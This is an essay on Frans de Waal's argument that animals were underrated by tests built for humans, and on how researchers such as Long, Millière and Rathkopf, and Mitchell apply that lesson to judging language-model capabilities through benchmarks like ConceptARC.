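# Frans de Waal's critique of human-centred animal tests, and what it implies for judging AI capabilities

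## De Waal's case against testing animals by human standards

Frans de Waal (1948–2024) was a Dutch-born primatologist who taught psychology at Emory University in Atlanta and directed its Living Links Center, which studies apes and monkeys. He worked in comparative psychology, the study of how minds differ across species. In *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016), he argued that scientists had long underrated animals by giving them tests suited to human hands, senses and interests. Writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted the argument or reached it independently, because they too must decide whether tests made for people can measure AI systems.

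De Waal wrote against the legacy of behaviourism, the school that dominated American psychology for much of the twentieth century. Behaviourists recorded how an animal's actions changed with reward and punishment, and did not speculate about its thoughts. Their standard apparatus was a small box in which a rat or pigeon pressed a lever for food. They also assumed the laws of learning were much the same in every species, so a rat could stand in for an elephant. The book's prologue, part of which appears in A World of Edo Art's *Creatures of the Land*, describes a rival school that saw animals as robots with inborn instincts. Neither school thought an animal's inner life worth studying. Some researchers did, including the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who watched chimpanzees use boxes and sticks to reach bananas overhead. Later experimenters adapted his puzzles for gibbons and elephants.

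Behaviourists had a reason for their caution. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to an animal or machine without enough evidence, had embarrassed the field before, most famously over Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums and in fact took cues from the people around it. De Waal thought the fear of this error had produced the opposite one. He called it anthropodenial: refusing in advance to attribute human-like mental traits to animals. (He also used "anthropomorphism" more loosely than the definition above, and in an essay on the website of Emory University he called some forms of it scientifically acceptable.)

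Two further ideas are central to his book. The first is Umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as an organism perceives it through its own senses. De Waal, writing in The Scientist, repeats Uexküll's example of the eyeless tick, which climbs a grass stem and waits for the smell of butyric acid from a mammal's skin. A test that relies on sight would reveal nothing about what a tick can do. The second is the distinction between performance, how well an animal does on a test, and competence, what it can do under good conditions. De Waal's best-known stories all concern a gap between performance and competence.

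### Gibbons, elephants and bored chimpanzees

Gibbons have long, hooked hands that suit swinging from branches but make it hard to pick things up from a flat surface. In *Different Minds*, Mirsky (2016) records de Waal's account of how this misled researchers. Experimenters set out several strings, one of them tied to food, and waited for the animal to pick up the right one. Other primates did, but the gibbons did nothing, and researchers concluded that they were less intelligent. Then Benjamin Beck repositioned the strings so that gibbons could grab them, and they did as well as the other primates. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* retells the story differently, with the gibbons raking in a banana with a stick.

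*Cognitive Flexibility in Gibbons (Hylobatidae)* (Cunningham, 2006) describes Beck's 1967 experiment in detail. Beck gave four gibbons a series of puzzles modelled on Köhler's, with the ends of the strings raised off the table. In the easiest, the gibbon had only to pull in a string with a piece of banana on the end. In the hardest, the string ran round a peg, and the gibbon had to pull in a direction that first moved the food away. Three of the gibbons solved every puzzle, and the fourth, an adult female, mastered all but one of middling difficulty. Average times ranged from 8.5 seconds on the simplest puzzle to 94 seconds on the hardest.

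This supports de Waal, with some complications that his short version leaves out. Cunningham's description includes no trials with the strings lying flat, so the change from failure to success seems to be between different gibbons in different studies. When Beck laid out a string with no food attached, all four gibbons still pulled it in. Beck thought they were interested in the string itself, but Cunningham suggests they may not have understood what it was for. In Cunningham's own experiments, gibbons did well at raking in food when the rake was already in line with it, but poorly when they had to position the rake themselves. Beck had removed one obstacle without settling how much gibbons understand about tools. The wider record supports de Waal's general point. *The string-pulling paradigm in comparative psychology* (Jacobs and Osvath, 2015) reviewed more than 200 studies of over 160 species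 and found that results often depend on a species' ecology, especially on whether it uses its limbs to forage.

Elephants had failed to use sticks to reach food in experiments. Some researchers suggested that they failed because the large, widely spaced neurons in their brains process information slowly. De Waal offers a simpler explanation. An elephant finds food by smelling with its trunk, and holding a stick with the trunk interferes with smelling.

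The main evidence comes from *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (Foerder, Galloway and colleagues, 2011), a study of three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. The researchers first placed fruit beyond the bars of the indoor enclosure and supplied bamboo sticks. None of the elephants reached for the fruit with a stick, though they used the sticks to scratch themselves and to pry at the doors. The team then moved outdoors, hung a branch baited with fruit from a cable, and added something to stand on, which for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, was a sturdy plastic cube. He failed to get the fruit in six sessions, but in the seventh he rolled the cube under it, put his front feet on the cube and pulled down the branch. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to reach blossoms on a tree at the edge of the yard. He later fetched the cube from a hiding place, and used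 a tractor tyre when the team took the cube away.

Foerder and colleagues suggest that earlier studies had failed because a trunk curled round a stick loses much of its sense of smell and touch. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the contrast between stick and cube and did not test it separately. The result also comes from only one of three elephants, Kandula. The two females had an aluminium tub to stand on and had learned to push large objects, yet they never moved the tub in a combined 28 sessions. The passage about Kandula that a review in Inference quotes from de Waal's book does not mention them. One of them, Kandula's mother, is arguably a better example for de Waal's argument. Observers had several times seen her move objects and stand on them to reach things when she was an adolescent, but an experimenter who knew only her test sessions would have concluded that she lacked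 the ability.

De Waal ran the touch task himself. The animal put an arm through a sleeve and had to tell objects apart by feel. Monkeys would do 100 or 200 trials in a row, almost perfectly. Two young chimpanzees did 10 or 20 perfectly well, then lost interest and preferred to play with de Waal and tickle him, so their overall score fell below the monkeys'. Judged by total score, the monkeys would have seemed more intelligent. Without changing the test, de Waal looked at the early trials separately and found that the chimpanzees understood the problem. He also says that they scored lower because they were more intelligent, but this is a guess, since the trials show only that they got bored, which can happen whether or not an animal is intelligent.

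De Waal gives a clearer example of the same thing in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, an excerpt from the book. His capuchin monkeys did badly on a face-recognition task, but only on one day of the week, when a fidgety student volunteer made them nervous. Their scores rose sharply after the student left the project.

### An argument about evidence and an argument about kinship

These cases support the view that a failed test counts against an ability only to the extent that an animal with the ability would have passed. If gibbons cannot pick up a flat string, a gibbon will fail whether or not it understands strings, and the experimenter learns almost nothing. Failure on a test that doesn't suit the animal is therefore weak evidence, which is why de Waal advises finding tests that fit "an animal's temperament, interests, anatomy, and sensory capacities," as quoted in the *Inference* review.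 He also likes the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but this is too strong if taken literally, since repeated failure on a test that does suit the animal is a reason to doubt the ability.

Following this advice makes species harder to compare, according to the same review, because each has its own test. To address this, the psychologist Alan Kamil proposed in 1988 giving every species a battery of tasks that all draw on one ability but differ in everything else, so that no single awkward feature decides the result. The advice can also let an enthusiast excuse any failure by blaming the test. The claim that a test is unfair is only a hypothesis until animals succeed with the supposed obstacle removed. Beck and Foerder's team each identified a particular obstacle, the grip in one case and the blocked trunk in the other, and showed that at least some animals succeeded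 once it was out of the way.

De Waal also argues that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, similar mental processes probably lie behind the behaviour. His favourite example is tickling a young chimpanzee, which has the same ticklish spots as a child and pants in the rhythm of human laughter. In Portside's *What I Learned From Tickling Apes*, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the ape is in a different state of mind. He adds that apes and humans have the same brain regions and neurotransmitters, and that scientists study fear in rats to treat human phobias. The argument is weaker for more distantly related species. In *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It*, he describes anthropomorphism and anthropodenial as inversely related, so denying similarities to humans is the bigger risk with an ape and projecting human traits is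 the bigger risk with an octopus.

The reviewer in *Inference* objects that similar function is not evidence of common descent, because unrelated lineages under similar pressures can develop similar abilities. One example is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. In one experiment, an animal is offered two equal portions of food, and it gets both only if it starts with the one that would otherwise be taken away. Adult wrasse learn this easily, but capuchins, orangutans and half the chimpanzees in the study had not learned it after 100 attempts. The wrasse probably do well because they deal every day with resident fish that will wait and passing fish that will not. A good score therefore need not come from a mind like an ape's. The experiment also strengthens de Waal's claim that some tests don't suit the animals taking them, which doesn't depend on how species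 are related.

### Ayumu

De Waal's favourite example is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University who, he writes, put human memory to shame in 2007. The claim goes back to *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, in which Inoue and Matsuzawa trained three mothers and their offspring to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen. They then ran two memory tests, and much of the later confusion comes from treating the two as one.

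In the masking task, white squares covered the remaining numerals as soon as the animal touched the first, so it had to remember where each one had been. The animal could look for as long as it wanted before that first touch. The task used up to nine numerals, and a random guesser would get all nine in the right order once in 362,880 tries. Ayumu performed best.

The timed task used only five numerals, and the computer hid them after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest exposure lasted about as long as one eye movement, too little time to look round the screen. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine university students. According to CBS News, Ayumu and the students both scored about 80 per cent at the longest exposure. At the shorter ones, Ayumu stayed near 80 per cent while the students fell to about 40. Ai did worse than the average student, so the headline result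 came from one exceptional animal.

The objection is that the chimpanzees had more practice than the students. In the timed comparison, each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials and each student had one. Ayumu's scores held steady across exposure times from the first session, so the extra sessions cannot fully explain his performance, but by then he had long experience of ordering numerals and remembering masked ones. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and both reached Ayumu's level, about 79 per cent at 210 milliseconds. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two more people, who scored 93 and 97 per cent according to Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh (2013) in *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia*.

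De Waal replies that the trained humans matched Ayumu only on five numerals, whereas Ayumu remembers nine with 80 per cent accuracy, "something no human has managed so far." He told Mirsky that he did not know why they had stopped at five, but the obvious reason is that the published timed task used five. In the same interview, he describes Ayumu recalling nine numerals after a 200-millisecond glimpse. This combines the nine numerals of the masking task with the 200-millisecond glimpse of the timed task, a result the 2007 paper does not report.

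The reply still has some merit. In his 2021 retrospective, *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa says that people who repeated the tests many times improved, but none equalled Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals in the masking task. Humans can usually do it if they study the screen for ten or twenty seconds. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the timed task online, and about 170 people played. With five numerals at 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players averaged within 5 per cent of Ayumu's score. With nine, only 75 of 2,347 attempts succeeded. They also cite a report of chimpanzees getting 80 per cent with eight numerals at 210 milliseconds. But the median player completed 24 trials, while Ayumu had trained for years. It is still unclear whether a person with comparable training could match him on the longer sequences.

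It is also unclear what the scores measure. In a later Kyoto experiment, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, accuracy fell as the number of numerals rose, even when the numerals stayed visible, so part of the difficulty was not due to memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and estimated chimpanzee working memory at about two items, roughly that of a child of four or five.

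The gibbons were tested under conditions that were unfair to them. The Ayumu experiment was instead unfair to the humans, because the students were untrained and performed below their competence. Equal practice is the kind of correction De Waal asks for when an animal is losing, but he presented the human practice sessions as a symptom of wounded pride and quoted Matsuzawa's dismay at people's need to be superior in everything.

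*Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, by Rik Smits, argues that de Waal replaces one dogma with another. The old dogma held that animals are unthinking response machines. The new one, according to Smits, is Darwin's idea that human and animal minds differ only in degree, which de Waal illustrates as settled fact when he should be testing it. The charge is fair against some of de Waal's rhetoric, since he labels scholars who see a sharp break between human and animal minds "Neo-Creationists". But he does allow that humans are special in some ways, and continuity is a reasonable starting assumption if one is prepared to drop it when the evidence goes against it. Smits's criticism applies to de Waal's argument from kinship, but a flat string is a bad test for a gibbon whether or not Darwin was right about degrees.

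### The same question for AI

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers score and compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. Capability evaluation is the broader work of testing what a system can do. Many of the tests are exams written for people, or imitations of them, but a language model has no human body and has trained on far more text than anyone could read. A low score may therefore reflect a feature of the test that has little to do with the ability being tested, as with the gibbons, and practice may explain much of a high score.

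## The view that human-style tests underrate AI

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long applied de Waal's argument to language models in an essay for Asterisk that names de Waal and adapts the title of his book. Long thought the study of language models was about where the study of animals had been in the mid-twentieth century. Psychologists remembered being fooled by Clever Hans, and AI researchers remembered ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychoanalyst with simple rules and that people too readily credited with a mind. In Long's view, AI researchers now risked overcorrecting as the behaviourists had. Some would not use psychological words for a model, or called every model "just" a predictor of the next word.

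Long objects that this description fits every language model equally well, so it cannot explain how they differ. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4 both predict text, but GPT-4 could pass the bar exam and solve logic puzzles far beyond GPT-2. He also describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model recommended the tower to visitors to Italy but still located the rest of Paris correctly, which is hard to explain if it had only stored strings of words. In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky suggested, without checking, that ChatGPT might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people. When readers tried the sentence, ChatGPT understood it. All these systems are now long out of date.

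Long's closest parallel to the gibbons involves GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that often failed mathematical word problems when it had to answer at once. If the user added "Let's think step by step", it wrote out its reasoning and often got the answer right. Long compares this to a gibbon grabbing a tool that dangles within reach. The phrase works because a language model writes one token (a chunk of text, often a word or part of one) at a time and can do only so much computation before each token. Once it has written down an intermediate step, it can build on it.

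Scrap paper is perhaps a better comparison than the gibbon's string. Beck's raised strings let gibbons show an ability they already had, whereas paper extends what a person can do. Someone who can multiply four-digit numbers only on paper has a real ability, but can't do the same multiplication mentally. Whether GPT-3 "could" solve the problems therefore depends on which ability the tester had in mind. Long also warns that testers can easily make the Clever Hans mistake with language models, because developers train the models to please users, and users can reveal their expectations in the prompt without meaning to.

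### One standard of evidence

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, criticises sceptics more harshly. He cites de Waal and thinks that people now direct anthropodenial at AI as well. He argues that people call a crow intelligent when it uses tools to solve a problem in several steps, but when a language model solves a comparable problem, they ask for proof of "real" understanding and often cannot say what would count as proof. Gilestro calls this the mimicry trap, a definition of intelligence that some kind of being cannot meet whatever it does. He asks for a single standard, stated in advance and applied equally to animals and machines. A model's success by that standard would be evidence of intelligence, but not proof.

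One of Gilestro's examples is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which six language models and a group of non-experts judged whether news sources were reliable. The models identified 85 to 97 per cent of the sources that experts had rated unreliable, while the people did about as well as chance. The researchers still warned of an "illusion of knowledge" because, they said, the models relied on word associations. Gilestro objects that nobody would say this of a person with the same score, and he seems right that this is a double standard. But a model that relies on word associations might do badly on unfamiliar sources, and anyone who plans to rely on it needs to know whether it does. Gilestro accepts this and says the remedy is to test the model on new cases.

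De Waal supports Gilestro's case less than Gilestro suggests. The sentence he quotes from de Waal is about related species that behave alike, and a language model has no relatives in that sense. Gilestro replies that researchers call octopuses intelligent because of what they do, even though octopuses split from the human line more than 600 million years ago. That is a fair reply, but it relies on behaviour alone and gives up de Waal's argument from kinship.

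Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, also cite de Waal's book, and they argue against dismissing a language model as "just a next-token predictor". Evolution selects for leaving descendants, so one could as easily call people "just next-child producers", but a simple goal can produce a complicated system. The phrase is also often inaccurate now, since developers further train most models with human feedback and other rewards. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that language models think, but they argue that naming the training goal can't settle the question.

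### Failures with another cause

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) give the most developed version of the view in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, published in *Computational Linguistics*. Anthropocentric bias means judging another kind of mind by human standards without a reason for applying them. Their preprint does not cite de Waal, but they argue as he does and take several ideas from comparative psychology.

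Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance from competence, which they define as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions. AI researchers often warn that a good score need not show competence, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers seldom apply the same caution to bad scores. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the ability being tested. This assumption overlooks auxiliary factors, which are other causes of failure. An animal may ignore a mark on its face in a mirror because it doesn't care about the mark, and a nervous student may fail an exam on material she knows. In language models, Millière and Rathkopf distinguish extra demands in the task, limits on computation at the time of the test, and interference between processes inside the model.

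Their main example of an extra demand comes from *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024), which borrowed the idea from research on children. Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, and it had to answer 1 or 2. They asked twice, once with the sentences in each order. In the other version, they asked no question and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence.

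The models generally did better when they were not asked a question. Two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, answered the question barely better than chance. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, which makes sense if larger models handle the question itself better. The evidence for this shrinkage was weak for grammar (p = 0.046, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05) but stronger for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005). Hu and Frank tested only models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Most models people use now have had that training, so a plain question is probably much less of an obstacle for them.

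Some linguists reject the probability test altogether. Evelina Leivada and colleagues point out that people can judge a sentence without a second one to compare it with. If probabilities reflected knowledge of grammar, they argue, there should be a cut-off with grammatical sentences above it and ungrammatical ones below, but no such cut-off works well.

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) reply that even a model with a good grasp of grammar would have no such cut-off, because the probability of a sentence also depends on its message. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Suppose a message has probability P(m), a writer makes a grammatical error with a small probability ε, and K different errors are possible. The correct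 sentence then has a probability of about (1 − ε)P(m), and the version with one particular error has a probability of about ε(1 − ε)P(m)/K. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(m), so the correct version is about K/ε times as likely whatever the message. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, it is about 1,000 times as likely. Comparing two versions of the same sentence therefore removes the effect of meaning, unlike comparing unrelated sentences. Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, and the results matched its predictions.

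This refutes the argument from the missing cut-off, but not the linguists' other point, that people can say whether a single sentence is grammatical and many of these models could not. Probabilities are good evidence that a model has learned a grammatical rule, but not that it judges sentences as people do.

### Practice for the humans, none for the models

A comparison can also be unfair because one side gets more help. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four versions of GPT-2 on sentences with one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man holds are red", a model has to give "holds" a higher probability than "hold", because the man is singular, and then "are" a higher probability than "is", because the keys are plural. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb. Lakretz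 and colleagues then added a three-word phrase, such as "near the cabinet", between "man" and "holds". When the noun in that phrase was plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", all four models chose the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time. People also found such sentences hard but did better than chance.

The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian by Lakretz and others, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one psychology students read sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed an error. They received instructions, did 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. GPT-2 was given only the beginning of a sentence.

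Andrew Lampinen pointed out the difference in 2023 and gave language models a prompt with a few examples, in place of the students' preparation. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Examples may teach a model the task as well as explain it, but so may 80 practice trials with feedback, so objecting to the examples doesn't restore the human advantage. The Ayumu dispute was also about unequal preparation, though in that case the chimpanzee had practised more than the people.

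### Adding in the wrong chunks

Numbers provide a cleaner case, though Millière and Rathkopf do not discuss it. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023 on the addition of numbers with seven to nine digits. These models split a long number into tokens of three digits, starting from the left. People who add by hand line the digits up from the right. The difference shows in the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

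| | Split from the left | Split from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With the split from the right, one can add each column separately: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. In other sums, a 1 may carry over into the next column. With the split from the left, the columns don't match. The tokens 830 and 352 are in units of ten thousand, while 118 is in units of a hundred thousand, so no token in the answer is the sum of the two above it.

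Singh and Strouse forced the split from the right by writing the numbers with commas. On 90 sums, each preceded by eight worked examples, GPT-3.5 went from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent correct and GPT-4 from 84.4 to 98.9. Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well, so the gain was not due to commas being familiar. Separators that kept the split from the left did not help, so the extra tokens were not the cause either. The problem was almost entirely confined to sums like the one above, where the answer is longer than both numbers. In a larger set of such sums, GPT-3.5 scored 8.25 per cent without separators. When it gave a wrong answer of the right length, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth, where the second token begins, was always wrong.

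This experiment is the most like Beck's, because removing one identifiable obstacle raised the scores while the models and the sums stayed the same. The lower score was still accurate for anyone who typed in numbers without commas.

Gilestro makes a similar point about a once-famous error. Early language models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry" as two. They received the word as tokens, something like "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. As Gilestro says, the error reflects how the models process text and is a poor reason to deny them intelligence. However, the models could not reliably count letters, so a failing grade on a test of that ability would have been correct.

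During 2023, the effect of commas weakened in an updated GPT-4, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, avoid the misalignment. These scores don't measure what current models can do. Gilestro notes that by 2025, Google's Gemini had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

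### Time to think, and interference

Much of the change since these experiments has come from giving models more computation before they answer. Step-by-step prompting was an early way to do this. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to write long chains of reasoning without special prompting. Testers can limit how many tokens such a model uses to reason, and Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 study in which higher limits raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions. Failure under a low limit is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

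They also describe an experimental model that refines its answer without writing anything down. One question was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the answer after a few rounds of computation, but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct, although neither the model nor the question had changed.

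It is hard to say how much computation counts as "ideal conditions". A person with unlimited time could open a combination lock by trying every combination, but that wouldn't show skill at picking locks. Millière and Rathkopf set no limit on computation, so a score means little unless the tester also reports how much computation the system was allowed.

Interference is the least familiar of their factors, and the evidence for it comes from networks trained only to do addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. In work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, a network had memorised answers to particular sums and also developed a method that worked for any sum. The memorised answers kept interfering with its results on new sums until further training removed them. So a model can contain a working method and still fail. It is not yet known whether this often happens in large language models.

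### A different method can still be a good one

The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, concerns successes. It means denying that a system has an ability because it does the task differently from humans. They give the example of a model that adds by an unfamiliar method. The model can add if its method works for sums in general, however strange it looks to a person, but not if it has only memorised a huge table of sums, because it would then fail on any sum outside the table.

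GPT-3.5's arithmetic illustrates the distinction. People find sums harder when there are more digits to carry, but Singh and Strouse found no clear effect of carrying on the model's accuracy. That finding and the regularity of the model's errors suggest that GPT-3.5 followed a procedure of its own. Its strangeness is no reason to dismiss it, but it almost always failed when the answer had an extra digit, so there is good reason to say it wasn't general.

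A tester who sees only answers may be unable to tell a general method from a large lookup table, or a missing ability from a blocked one. Millière and Rathkopf therefore recommend pairing behavioural tests with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Researchers would start with a human ability, look for the process that produces it in the model, and revise their idea of the ability based on what they find. The clock-face experiments show that this can work on small networks, but it is much harder on large ones. Millière and Rathkopf also acknowledge that researchers can find a pattern that resembles a human concept but contributes little to what the model does.

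Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and language models learn from text that humans wrote. One might therefore argue that human cognition is the only sensible yardstick. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they object to treating every feature of how humans perform an ability as a requirement for having it. If the definition of reasoning includes the brain tissue that carries it out, no computer could reason, and experiments would be irrelevant to the question.

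That answer works for general questions about what a model can do, but it is weaker when the question is itself about people. Someone who wants to know whether a model can replace a translator, or whether it learns grammar as a child does, has a reason to apply human standards. By Millière and Rathkopf's own definition, applying them in such cases is not a bias.

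## The view that human-style tests overrate AI

Animal research also gives reason for caution about good scores. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He appeared to do sums, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could perform when the trainer was absent, and an official inquiry in 1904 declared his abilities genuine.

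Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907. In some trials, the questioner did not know the answer, and in others, Hans could not see the questioner's face. A horse that could add should still have answered correctly, but Hans failed in both kinds of trial. He had learned to stop tapping when he saw small changes in people's faces. People made these changes without meaning to, and Pfungst could not hide his own even when he tried.

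Much like Beck with the gibbons, Pfungst changed something that should not have mattered if the accepted explanation were right. Scores went up when Beck removed an obstacle and down when Pfungst removed a source of help.

### Exams that assume a human memory

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, applied this lesson to AI in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Mitchell also published the argument as *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026). Her write-up of the talk does not mention de Waal, but she too borrows her methods from the study of animals, and also of babies. Her principles ask researchers to:

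- watch for their own habit of seeing human traits in other beings
- test rival explanations with controls
- vary the test items
- find out how a system reaches its answers
- separate performance from competence
- study errors and publish negative results.

She complains that most AI studies report accuracy on a benchmark and stop there.

Exams written for people are a particular problem. A medical licensing exam works for people partly because nobody can memorise everything written about medicine, so a candidate who passes can probably handle questions that were not on the paper. A language model can memorise far more text, so the same mark is weaker evidence that it can handle new questions. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and a test can have this for people but not for machines. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop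 Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for tests designed for AI. De Waal worried mostly that unsuitable tests made scores too low, but they can also make scores too high.

A human-style test can overrate a model when test items appear in its training data, which is called contamination. The model may also have seen questions similar enough to the test items to piece together an answer from them. It can also use a shortcut, a pattern in the items that leads to the right answer without the ability being tested, much as the horse Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by reading the questioner's face.

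Even a careful experiment can fail to rule out shortcuts. In Mitchell's example, a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a circle up a hill and another push it down. They nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers ran controls to rule out simpler explanations. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced only after the helper had got it to the top. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the circle down. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this kind of argument.

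Gilestro answers the contamination objection by saying that every learner learns through exposure. He is right that nobody thinks less of a doctor for having read textbooks. But if she saw the exam questions in advance, her mark no longer shows how she would do on different ones. The objection is to what people infer from the score, and it would be met by testing on new cases, as Gilestro himself proposes.

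### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group looked for shortcuts in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent at its high setting, while people averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set.

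Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 tasks in a simpler set called ConceptARC. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, had built the set around basic ideas such as "inside and outside", and at that time people did far better on it than machines. The three models received the grids either as images or as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour, and had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The team then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong, and did the same for rules from people in the 2023 study.

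In one task, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude's rule was the same. Gemini's rule was to rank the shapes by size, break ties by the digit representing their colour, and remove the first two, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. In another task, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to list the rarest digits in ascending order and pick the second, which happened to give the right answer.

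With digits, o3 scored about as well as people, who got 73 per cent of the grids right. The table gives the percentages for models that could also write and run Python code.

| | Right grids (digits) | Right grids with an unintended or wrong rule (digits) | Right grids (images) | Intended rules (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
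| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

In her talk, Mitchell summarised the digit results by saying that when their answers were right, models stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time and people about 90 per cent. The human figure is uncertain because about 19 per cent of the rules that went with people's right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. The gap would almost vanish if all of those people had missed the intended idea, but that is unlikely, and people also referred to shapes and objects in their rules more often than the models did. However, the people had seen only images, so digits could not have misled them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would use the same shortcuts. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score shows humanlike abstraction, and that the models' own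 rules are enough for this.

With images, accuracy underrated the models' grasp of the rules. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, often because they misjudged the grid's size or put objects slightly out of place. Even the digit scores were sometimes too low. Claude's score without Python rose from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent when the team accepted right answers in the wrong format. Such errors of size, placement and format are auxiliary factors of the kind that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

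### Newer models

The version of the study accepted for NeurIPS 2026 adds no newer models on ConceptARC, but it reports a small experiment with GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles. The team replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as & and %, and changed nothing else. In two runs, GPT-5.2's scores fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model had become too used to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. That is plausible, but rows of symbols may also split into tokens less conveniently than rows of digits, as numbers without commas did for GPT-3.5.

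*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could use one ARC rule in several ways. A model had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests on more than 8 per cent.

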